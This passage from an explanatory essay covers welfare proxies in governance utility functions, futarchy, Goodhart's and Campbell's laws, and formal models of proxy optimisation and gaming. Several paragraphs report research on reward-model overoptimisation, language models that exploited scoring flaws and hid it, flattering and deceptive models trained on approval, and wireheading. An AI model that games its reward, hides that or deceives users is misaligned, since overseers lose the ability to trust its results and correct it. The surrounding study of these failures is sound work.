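# Measurable stand-ins for human welfare in a governance utility function, and how to keep them from being gamed

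## What is a governance utility function, and why does it need proxies for welfare?

A governance utility function is a formula that turns measured facts about a population into one score, so that whoever chooses policies can pick those with the highest expected score. Economists have long worked with such formulas, which they call social welfare functions. The designer wants the score to track welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Welfare can't be measured directly, so the formula has to use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it, such as years lived, money earned or survey answers.

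*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Robin Hanson, 2007) sketches a simple function of this kind for a central bank. For each of the next forty quarters, the function takes the growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) and subtracts the unemployment rate, the inflation rate and a penalty for abrupt changes. It then adds up the quarters with weights. A quarter with 3% growth, 5% unemployment and 2% inflation scores −4 before the penalty. Even this short formula contains a moral judgement, since it treats a percentage point of unemployment as exactly as bad as a percentage point of inflation. It also leaves out health, friendship and most of what people care about, which may be tolerable for a central bank but would not be for a whole government.

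### Where a government would use one

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes a form of government based on such a function. In this system, which he calls futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets pick the policies expected to raise it. He calls the measure GDP+ because it starts from GDP and can add what GDP omits, such as lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness.

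An AI system that plans or advises for a government would need a function too. If officials ask it to rank a thousand possible budgets, somebody has to specify what makes one outcome better than another, or the system will rank the budgets by a standard nobody chose. Economists already use a much simpler planner in the DICE model of climate policy, one who weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Charles Manski (2025) explains in *What is the General Welfare?* that the model in effect equates social welfare with the discounted value of world output. A dollar of damage therefore counts the same whether it falls on a rich country or a poor one.

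A legislature could also write a minimum score on the function into law and require regulators to block anything that would push the score below it. Agencies now follow the looser practice of publishing impact statements that list the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. The Living Library's *Nonsectarian Welfare Statements* describes an ideal statement that would trace a rule's effects on each of several components of welfare, but says that measuring them all isn't feasible. Existing law gives regulators little help in choosing the minimum score. The United States Constitution twice names the general welfare as an aim, but Manski points out that neither its text nor any later statute or Supreme Court ruling clarifies what the phrase means.

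### How a decision market works

Futarchy relies on decision markets, where bets count only if a given policy goes through. Suppose a country scales its welfare measure, W, from 0 to 1, and someone proposes a national congestion charge. Two markets open. In the first, people trade an asset that will pay W dollars once the statistical agencies have measured W, so a score of 0.64 pays 64 cents. These trades stand only if the charge becomes law; otherwise everyone gets their money back. In the second, people trade the same asset, but the trades stand only if the charge does not become law.

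A trader in the first market neither gains nor loses if the charge fails, so she can ignore every future in which it does. If she expects W to average 0.64 in the remaining futures and the price is 0.60, she buys, which pushes the price up. The price should settle near what traders jointly expect welfare to be if the charge passes, which Hanson writes as E[W|N], with N for the new policy. The second market yields E[W|Q], with Q for the status quo. If the prices settle at 0.64 and 0.61, the charge becomes law, the second market refunds its traders, and the first pays out when the agencies report.

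Hanson requires the gap to be clear, so that proposals do not become law because of random price movements. In one of his examples, the gap, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks, must be at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers. He bases his case for trusting the prices on records such as that of election betting markets, which came closer to the result than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. National welfare decades ahead is much harder to forecast than an election result, which everyone soon knows and nobody disputes. There is also little direct experience of decision markets. Hanson's *My Best Idea* (2026), written thirty years after he first posted the proposal, reports that organisations have begun trials only in the last few years.

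People disagree about whether the two prices measure what a policy causes. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that they do not, and an experiment based on one of Dynomight's examples gives the objection some support. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both, knowing that the organiser would flip whichever coin had the higher price at the close and that a contract on that coin would pay $1 for heads. A day before the close, everyone would learn which kind of coin B was. Coin A was the better choice at the outset, yet traders bid B's price far above A's. This was reasonable because the organiser would flip B only if it turned out to be the always-heads coin, so a contract on B would either pay in full or cost nothing.

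In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices mislead in this case, which he attributes to information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes making the decision when the prices are read. If the decision date is open, he would hold a new market at each possible decision point, with "wait" as one of the options. This seems adequate if the government must act on the prices at a fixed time, but a cabinet that treated them as advice and decided months later would still have the problem.

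Whatever the outcome of this dispute, a decision market forecasts the value of W that the agencies will report. If W is a poor stand-in for welfare, even accurate prices will steer the country towards the wrong goal.

### Why nobody can read welfare off an instrument

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself. Wealth does not qualify because it is good only for what it brings, as Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) notes. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive taxonomy, but Parfit's is enough to show the problem for a designer, since each family calls for a different measurement.

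Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so a hedonist designer would try to record feelings. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in without knowing it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism on this case alone, because hedonists can reply that our distaste for the machine is a habit that tends to make lives more pleasant. Still, a government that maximised recorded pleasure would have a strong reason to build the machine.

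Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. A designer who held this view would measure welfare by what people choose and what they will pay for. Parfit's counterexample is a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, addicting the whole population would raise it. Refined versions of the theory count only desires about one's life as a whole, or desires a person would have if fully informed. According to the encyclopedia, even these may get the explanation backwards, since people usually want something because they already think it is good.

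According to objective list theories, the remaining family, several things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. A designer using this approach might count years of schooling or close friends. Critics call it élitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only when they also please her or satisfy a desire. The designer would then need data both on the listed items and on people's pleasure or desires.

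Even if everyone agreed on a theory of welfare, it would still be hard to measure. Pleasure and pain are private, and the encyclopedia traces the popularity of desire theories to economists who wanted something they could observe, namely choices. Choices reveal how one person ranks her options, but not how much more an option matters to her than to someone else. Suppose Ann prefers a library to a road and Ben prefers the road. Numbers that fit their choices might be 3 for the library and 1 for the road for Ann, and 1 and 4 for Ben. The road then wins by 5 to 4. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten, they fit her choices just as well, but the library wins by 31 to 14. The designer can't tell which scale is right from anything Ann or Ben does in a shop or a voting booth.

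Manski describes how economists have tried to avoid such comparisons. In the 1930s some restricted themselves to changes that harm nobody, and found that they could say little about real policies, almost all of which harm somebody. Others began to add up what each person would pay for a change, reasoning that if the total is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. This method still compares people, and it gives the wishes of the rich more weight because they can pay more. Manski cites a review of criminal-justice research in which the method favours moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

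Hanson is less worried about these problems, and he is right that many uncertainties about individuals cancel out in large averages. We can be confident that people in Sweden are on average more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia without knowing what is best for any particular Ethiopian. But the gap between countries at opposite ends of the income scale is enormous, while a typical policy changes national welfare by so little that Hanson himself expects markets to miss it. He would bundle small decisions into general policies or judge them by narrower measures such as regional welfare, though averaging helps less as the measure narrows.

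### The view that welfare is a constructed tool

Some people who estimate welfare professionally, or want others to, reject the idea that there is a hidden quantity to find. They compare a welfare score to an election result, which must be counted honestly even though it doesn't reveal a fact about the universe. They think a country does better settling disputes this way than by force or rhetoric. T. M. Scanlon offers some philosophical support for this view. He doubts that any theory will explain what success in one's aims and good personal relations have in common, or how to compare them in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when someone weighs a well-paid job against living near friends.

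On the constructed view, there is no true score for a better instrument to approach, so a designer has to judge a measure by whether people accept it and can check it. That favours regular amendment and simple methods that an ordinary citizen could follow. Hanson's procedure would suit this well. Representatives start with GDP as the measure. Supporters of a change point to real or hypothetical choices where the new definition would lead to a better decision, and opponents point to choices where it would lead to a worse one. The representatives then decide which mistakes they can accept.

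Denying that welfare is real makes it harder to criticise a bad welfare function. Manski warns that economists sometimes choose a welfare function because it justifies conclusions they already favour. Someone who believes welfare is real can call such a function false, but someone who doesn't can only object that people never agreed to it, or wouldn't on reflection. That objection is weak when a majority has happily agreed to a measure that leaves a minority in misery. A designer can usually leave the metaphysics open, but the two views disagree in this case.

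### Four families of proxy and two ways to fail

On either view the function needs inputs, and there are several kinds of candidates. Physical measures record the state of people's bodies and surroundings. The simplest is lifespan, but Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being* notes that quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year, often serve as indicators of welfare. Economic measures such as GDP record what people produce, earn and own. Surveys ask people how they fare, for instance how satisfied they are with life on a scale from 0 to 10. A WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year.

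The remaining family, existential measures, concerns whether humanity or its civilisation survives over the long run. These measures are hard to use because nobody would be left to record a failure. Hanson observes that a betting market cannot pay out after the Earth is destroyed, and suggests that agencies estimate in hindsight how likely destruction was in past years and enter that probability into the function.

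All four are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Techdirt, *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information*, 2026). This failure can take two forms, which call for different defences.

Tampering changes a recorded figure without changing what it measures. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for The Times of Israel, filed a story about an Iranian missile attack. According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, gamblers on the betting site Polymarket then pressed him to write that the fallen debris came from an intercepted missile, because an interception would have settled their bets in their favour. One of them, who had staked $900,000, threatened his life. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings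 among the year's scandals. Hanson thinks tampering to bias a policy is much harder than tampering to win a bet, because the culprit would have to promise, credibly and in secret, to corrupt the figure if the decision went one way and leave it alone if it went the other. That argument assumes the culprit works through the market, so it doesn't cover officials who both choose the policies and supervise the statistics.

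With neglect, the measured quantity really rises, but at the expense of parts of welfare that nobody measures. Hanson's example is the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded by the ton of nails and made a few enormous ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may likewise neglect everything else. Hanson answers that a welfare function can include every factor that matters, however noisy the measurement, because noise bothers market traders much less than a teacher whose salary is at stake. He would even have independent commissions rank the beauty of city centres and include the median ranking in the score. Noise is then no longer a reason to leave a factor out, but someone still has to think of each factor, and every added figure is one more that an interested party can tamper with.

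Having several agencies measure the same thing and taking the median is a fair defence against tampering. It doesn't help with the nails, because every agency would weigh them correctly. Recognising tampering also requires less agreement about what welfare is than recognising a flawed proxy does. If a government forged its mood surveys, hedonists and their opponents would all call it tampering. If it put a harmless mood-lifting drug in the water supply, the surveys would be accurate and people would feel better. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with that score, while someone who counts knowledge or real achievement as part of welfare might think the government was neglecting the whole population.

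## When does maximising a proxy make people worse off?

Maximising a proxy can make people better off even when the proxy leaves something out. For example, a government that maximises income may neglect people's free time and still leave them better off than before. Whether people benefit depends on what the optimiser gives up to raise the score, a trade-off that AI researchers have described in a simple model.

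### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as income, health and free time. True utility, meaning how well people's lives go, rises with every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so some combinations of features are out of reach, and each feature has a lower bound. An optimiser changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

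They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lower bound. Suppose the proxy includes income but omits free time, and people still have some free time. The optimiser could cut free time slightly without lowering the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase income, so the process hasn't settled yet. The same reasoning applies to any omitted feature that is still above its lower bound, however much people value it.

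Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero. The optimiser then ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots of the process, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, eventually dropping below its starting level whichever pair of features the proxy contained.

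The proof assumes that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for something else. This is doubtful for some parts of welfare. Sick workers produce less, so an optimiser that maximised only income would have a reason to keep workers healthy, but only until they retired.

### An example with numbers

Even when every omitted feature hits its lower bound, people may be better off than they were at the start. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has an example small enough to work by hand. There are two features, x and y, which he takes to be happiness and beauty, though income and free time will do just as well. Neither can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource limit is

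2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice the resources of the unit before. The best feasible state splits the resources evenly, with x and y both about 3.32 and a utility of about 6.64. An optimiser that maximises x will instead push y down to 0. Since 2^0 is 1, this leaves 19 for income, so x and utility both end at about 4.25.

Suppose the country starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6. This uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so the optimiser can begin by raising income without touching free time. After that it has to trade one for the other:

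| Income (x) | Free time (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In the final step, people give up one unit of free time to gain 0.08 units of income. An official who watched only the first column would see steady progress.

Now suppose the country starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4. The optimiser ends in the same place as before, but people gain, because utility there is 4.25. They would have gained far more if it had stopped at (4, 2), where utility is 6. A crude proxy can therefore help a country where utility starts low and harm one where it is already fairly high.

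### Which conditions guarantee harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a general condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states that reach at least that level and fit the resource limit form a compact set, ignoring the lower bounds on features. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction will either exceed the resource limit or bring utility below the chosen level.

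They prove that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous: maximising it will eventually push utility to or below any level we name, provided some omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness fails if, say, utility is x + 2y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. Trading x for y then always raises utility, so an optimiser that maximises y also maximises utility.

Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in his own example even though people who start at (2, 2) gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result describes what would happen if free time could fall far below zero, which is impossible.

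Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility never falls below 0, the set of states with utility of at least 0 includes every state that fits the resource limit, even those where some feature is arbitrarily low. But maximising a proxy can do damage even when misery has a limit. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps utility between 0 and 1. This preserves the ranking of states, and maximising x still leads to the same bad outcome, but Compactness no longer holds.

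He offers two replacements. One is Minimal Balance, which holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound. When it holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best feasible state. This is a modest conclusion, since people might still end up better off than they are now.

Actual Balance holds if some feature missing from the proxy starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound has lower true utility than the starting state. When it holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing. In the example, the highest utility reachable without free time is about 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. Minimal Balance holds at both points.

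Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for a government because it depends on questions people can discuss, such as whether we would be worse off than today if nobody had any free time, however rich we became. Answering them requires judging only which states are better, not how much better. The designer still has to rank states in which some people gain and others lose, so the problem of comparing Ann with Ben remains.

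Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the damage happens. A government that changes national income by a percent or two a year may never get near the bottom of the table, but an optimiser that can compare millions of policies and carry out the best one might get there much sooner.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

This model leaves out measurement error, misunderstood causes and cheating, all of which real governments face. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. The welfare examples here are only illustrations.

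Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, which is called a regressional effect. Hanson similarly argues that decisions magnify errors in national welfare measures. Suppose a government pilots 100 programmes and surveys the participants. The true effects and the survey errors both follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of one point. Across all 100 programmes the errors roughly cancel, but the programme with the best survey result will on average show a gain of about 3.5 points, of which only about 1.8 are real.

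The government should still choose that programme, because 1.8 points is more than it can expect from any other, but it shouldn't expect 3.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount if we know how large the errors tend to be.

Survey errors do more harm when they are larger for some programmes than for others. Suppose they are three times as large for half of the programmes. A government that ignores this difference and picks the programme with the highest measured gain will nearly always pick from the badly measured half. That programme will show a gain of about 7 points but deliver about 0.7, while the best-looking programme in the other half would have delivered about 1.6.

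Decision markets avoid part of this problem. Traders set prices before the agencies measure welfare, so the prices can't reflect measurement errors that nobody can foresee. But they will reflect any bias that traders expect, such as the agencies' known tendency to overrate new roads. Traders also make forecasting errors, so a government that picks the policy with the highest price will often pick one that traders have overrated.

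An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the world outside the range where people observed the link between the proxy and welfare. In countries where people live longer, they usually live better too. But a government that pushed lifespan far beyond anything on record might do it by keeping dying patients unconscious on machines for years. People could not foresee this from the old data, which include no such country. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate.

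A causal effect occurs when the government's own action breaks the link between the proxy and welfare. Suppose towns with more bookshops report higher life satisfaction, but only because prosperous towns have more of both. Subsidising bookshops would then increase their number without raising satisfaction. Manheim and Garrabrant also count tampering as a causal effect, where someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes pupils' marks.

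An adversarial effect occurs when people with other aims respond to the measure. Suppose a ministry pays regions for each family they lift above the poverty line. Regional officials may then give small sums to families just below the line and nothing to the poorest, because this earns more than spending the same money on the poorest. The poverty rate really does fall, and the officials haven't falsified anything.

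### Why rare, large errors matter

A measure can correlate closely with welfare and still be dangerous to maximise, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. They find that the effect on G of selecting options with higher and higher values of M depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, which describes how common very large gaps are. Wealth has a heavy tail, whereas human height has a thin one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

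Suppose first that the goal and the gap are independent and both follow normal distributions. A very high score then usually reflects both real welfare and luck. Welfare keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, although differences between the top scores become less informative.

Suppose welfare lies between 0 and 1, while the gap between the proxy score and welfare follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. An option that scores 50 must have a gap of at least 49, and a gap that large is almost as likely for a bad option as for a good one. As selection becomes stricter, expected welfare first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the average for options picked at random. If the gap follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner, expected welfare levels off without falling. When welfare and the gap both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.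 If welfare has the heavier tail, a top score is good evidence of high welfare.

In the power-law case, even a high correlation between a proxy and welfare offers little protection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 is safe only for picking out about the top half of the options, and one with a correlation of 0.99 only for the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. An AI system that chooses the best of a thousand budgets is picking the top 0.1%, so it would need an even higher correlation.

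In the cases so far, the government at worst does no better than by choosing at random. Harm can be unlimited only if the gap between score and welfare depends on welfare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every level of welfare, but its tail is heaviest where welfare is lowest. The highest scores then come mostly from terrible options, and expected welfare falls without limit. Neglect could plausibly create this pattern, because a policy that sacrifices everything else for income has both very low welfare and a score that is far too high.

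Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study more cases in which the goal and the gap depend on each other. With normal distributions, maximising the measure still raises the goal if the goal varies more than the gap. In another case they examine, the gap is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to go with low welfare. Maximising the measure then pushes welfare towards its minimum, and welfare falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling an already very high score divides expected welfare by about 4 for one fairly heavy tail and by about 16 for a lighter one. So when a designer judges a measure, whether it overrates the worst policies matters at least as much as how often it is badly wrong.

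It is an open question how often real policy measures behave like this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user who gradually becomes addicted to that content. The measure assumed too little addiction, but its correlation with the user's true satisfaction was still 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. They call this suggestive rather than compelling, which seems fair for a simulation with one invented user.

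### Experiments with learned rewards

Better evidence comes from AI training. Developers often build a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges and trained others to imitate it. When they optimised answers to score well on an imitation, the gold score rose at first and then fell, much like utility in the table above.

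They also considered which Goodhart effects their experiments could capture. If longer answers get better marks only because they tend to be more informative, optimisation could produce padding. They did not expect any adversarial effects, because the models of the time weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model. They warned that their results might stop holding once models could do so.

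The warning was reasonable. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding and other problems and hid that they were doing so. Other studies he cites found that models trained on users' approval became flattering and deceptive. Researchers have tested defences, such as scoring answers with several reward models at once or stopping training early. These can help, but the 2022 experiments had a gold score that showed exactly when to stop, and a government has no equivalent.

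### What a designer can do

A designer can begin by asking the Actual Balance question about everything the function omits. If losing all of something would leave people worse off than today, whatever happened to the score, the function should include it or the law should protect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the optimiser leaves all the omitted features unchanged, improving a suitably built proxy also improves welfare. But nobody can list everything that matters, let alone hold it constant.

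In the example, maximising income (x) gives about 2.4 points less utility than the best feasible state, so measuring and maximising true utility would be worth up to 2.4 points. If doing so would use up more than that, a country at (3, 3) would still be 1.75 points better off leaving things alone than maximising income.

Neth mainly advises against maximising any fixed proxy for long. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an ideal way to change the proxy, based on how much utility a unit of resources adds when spent on each feature. At (4, 2), a unit spent on free time adds four times as much utility as one spent on income, so the designer should stop rewarding income and start rewarding free time. If the designer keeps shifting resources from the feature where they add least utility to the one where they add most, and nothing else changes, the country will reach the best feasible state. But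 the designer must measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and Neth objects that anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

He finds two weaker methods more realistic. Designers can use several proxies and check that people do well on all of them, though every proxy may miss the same thing. Or they can pursue the best proxy they have, stop when life seems to be getting worse, and look for a better one. He considers stopping a plausible remedy for public policy, since it requires only a sense of whether things are improving. Even that may be hard to tell, because the harm may take years to appear, and a natural disaster could make life worse while the policy was working well.

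Keeping some good measures out of the utility function can give earlier warning that a proxy is failing. If policy aims to raise income, an agency could also survey free time and friendship, with nobody's budget depending on the answers. If those results fell during an income boom, that wouldn't prove the proxy had failed, but it would be a good reason to pause the policy and investigate. The law should also give somebody the power to pause it, because officials may otherwise have to continue a policy they can see is failing.

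These precautions may be too weak for a very capable optimiser. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. They assume a world where nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless, so that skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than acting at random. For example, an AI system that makes random changes to an electricity grid's software will probably cause a few minor problems, whereas one that expertly pursues the wrong target could do enormous damage.

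Ordinary government probably doesn't meet these conditions, because most budgets a parliament could pass today look much like last year's. Government would come closer if an AI system could find and carry out policies unlike any that people have tried. The designer would then need both to improve the proxy and to limit how hard the system optimises.

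## What makes a measure hard to game?

Once a government chooses policies by a score, many people have a reason to care what the score is. Some can raise it by making life better, but most will also have other ways to change it. A measure is hard to game when people who use those other ways lose more than they gain.

### Who might game it, and what they can change

Officials have a motive to game a measure if their budgets or re-election depend on the score. The people being measured may have one too, since residents have a reason to exaggerate their problems if reporting them brings their neighbourhood more money. Interviewers and statisticians can invent results for a bribe or to save work. Traders in a decision market may not care about the policy, but they profit if the figure moves the way they bet, and some will have bet on it falling. An AI system that maximises the score could also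 engage in what AI researchers call wireheading, a term Neth uses for agents that manipulate their own reward signal.

All of them can act on the world, the instrument, the report and the definition. Suppose a welfare measure includes average school test results. A school can change the world by teaching better, or by drilling pupils on the tested topics and neglecting everything else. It can also interfere with the instrument, here the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Physical instruments are vulnerable too, as in the suspected tampering with a temperature sensor in Paris.

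Someone at the ministry could raise the marks in the report afterwards. Or the minister could change the definition so that the weakest pupils no longer count towards the average. Nobody has to lie in this last case, and an auditor who checks the sums will find nothing wrong.

### Campbell's law

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. This general problem, now called Campbell's law, resembles Goodhart's law, but it treats the damage as a matter of degree and covers both tampering and neglect.

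One of his examples is the share of crimes that the police solve. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the crime. Prosecutors also gave burglars, even those caught in the act, lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. As well as making the records inaccurate, this led the courts to punish these burglars too lightly and close cases that nobody had solved.

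Campbell also compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. The vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. So to judge how secure a figure is, we need to know what people stand to gain by changing it as well as how it is protected.

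Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he noted exceptions. The American cost-of-living index, for example, seemed relatively immune to distortion even though the government regularly used it in decisions. This suggests that Campbell's law describes a tendency that good institutions can resist.

### A simple model of faking

A made-up example shows how the stakes and the cost of faking interact. Suppose a government pays a regional official w for each unit by which measured welfare rises. She can produce real improvement, e, at a cost to herself of e²/2k, and faked improvement, d, at a cost of d²/2c. The squares mean that each further unit costs more than the one before. A larger k makes real improvement easier, and a larger c makes faking easier. Her payoff is

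w(e + d) − e²/2k − d²/2c.

She increases real improvement until its marginal cost, e/k, equals w, so e = wk. Similarly, d = wc.

Let k = 1, c = 0.25 and w = 4. She then produces 4 units of real improvement and fakes 1, so one fifth of the measured gain of 5 is fake. If the government doubles w to 8, she produces 8 real units and fakes 2. The fake share is still one fifth, because it depends only on k and c, but what she spends on faking rises from 2 to 8.

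A government that knew the fake share could subtract it, but the share will differ from place to place. Suppose that in another region real improvement is slightly harder (k = 0.8) and faking is much easier (c = 1). With w at 4, the official there produces 3.2 real units and fakes 4, for a measured gain of 7.2. A government that compared the two regions by measured gain would copy the second, even though it had less real improvement.

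Penalties help if they are large enough. If the official expects to pay P for each unit she fakes, a faked unit is worth only w − P to her, so she fakes d = c(w − P) units, or none once P reaches w. With w = 4 and P = 3, she fakes 0.25 units. If w then doubles and P stays the same, she fakes 1.25, five times as much. To keep faking at 0.25, the government would have to raise P to 7, so penalties must grow with the stakes. They must also be larger when detection is unlikely. If auditors catch only one faked unit in ten, the fine must be 40 per unit for P to equal 4.

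Many kinds of tampering also take some effort to start, such as finding a statistician who will take a bribe. Without penalties, the official's profit from faking is w²c/2, which is 2 when w is 4 and 8 when w is 8. If starting takes effort equivalent to 3 on this scale, she won't fake at all at the lower stakes, but at the higher stakes she will fake as much as she would have otherwise. A measure may therefore go uncorrupted for decades and then fail soon after a government gives it real power, so we should be careful about trusting a welfare statistic just because nobody has corrupted it yet.

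The model assumes an official with no scruples, though many officials have them. It also leaves out neglect, because it treats every real improvement she makes as good for people.

### When weaker incentives work better

Paying less for the measured gain also reduces faking. Suppose each real unit is worth 5 to the country, and the official's costs count as losses but her pay is a transfer. If she couldn't fake anything, the government should set w to 5. If she can fake, with k = 1 and c = 0.25, the best w is 4, which yields a net benefit of 10. If w is 8, the country gains 40, but she spends 32 on real improvement and 8 on faking, so the net benefit is zero.

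Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise say in a footnote that if manipulating a measure wastes resources, an employer should weigh that waste against the extra work the incentive produces. Their main argument is that rewarding measured work can lead people to neglect unmeasured work, so it is sometimes better to offer no incentive at all.

"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" describes a worker who divides her time between two tasks. She doesn't mind working up to a certain point, so she will do some work for a fixed wage and divide her time as her employer asks. One task can't be measured, but the whole job is worthless if she ignores it. The other is useful and measurable. If the employer offers even a small reward for the measurable task, she will spend all her time on it, because the other task earns her nothing extra. The employer therefore does best to pay a fixed wage. For example, a homeowner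 who wants careful and courteous builders shouldn't pay them a bonus for finishing on time.

This result holds even for a worker who is indifferent to risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay. It holds only if she would do a decent job without a reward and the tasks compete for her attention. If teaching arithmetic makes it easier to teach reasoning, then rewarding schools for arithmetic may improve both. When tasks compete, the reward for one should be weaker the harder it is to measure performance on the others.

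Holmstrom and Milgrom find some support for their theory in the fast-food industry. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after paying royalties, whereas managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. A manager paid based on this year's sales might let the restaurant run down, but a franchisee who did so would reduce her own future profits. The difference in pay could have other explanations, however.

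They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A government could pay a vaccination service per vaccination, for example, and pay the people who set health policy a flat salary. Campbell similarly wanted researchers to evaluate policies and never individual administrators, partly because people will sabotage a measurement that threatens their careers.

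This advice is of limited help with a governance utility function. Even if every official earns a flat salary, the score still determines which policies become law, so the companies and regions that profit from those policies will want to influence it.

### What competition adds

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) argues that competition can corrupt a measure even if nobody intends to game it. People whose methods score well keep their jobs and train their successors, so those methods spread. The paper builds on Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath's model of science, in which careless methods produce more papers. Careless laboratories then train more of the next generation, and their methods take over even though no scientist has changed methods to get ahead.

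Braganza simulates 100 people who compete on a proxy. He represents how each person works as a direction between two axes, one for the proxy and one for the real goal. In his main example, the axes are 45 degrees apart, so ten units of effort aimed only at the proxy add 10 to the proxy and about 7 to the goal, while ten units aimed only at the goal add about 7 to the proxy and 10 to the goal. Someone who works only for the goal must work about 41% harder to get the same proxy score as someone who works only for the proxy. In each round, people adjust their effort, and those who score too low risk losing their place to a newcomer who has learned from a winner.

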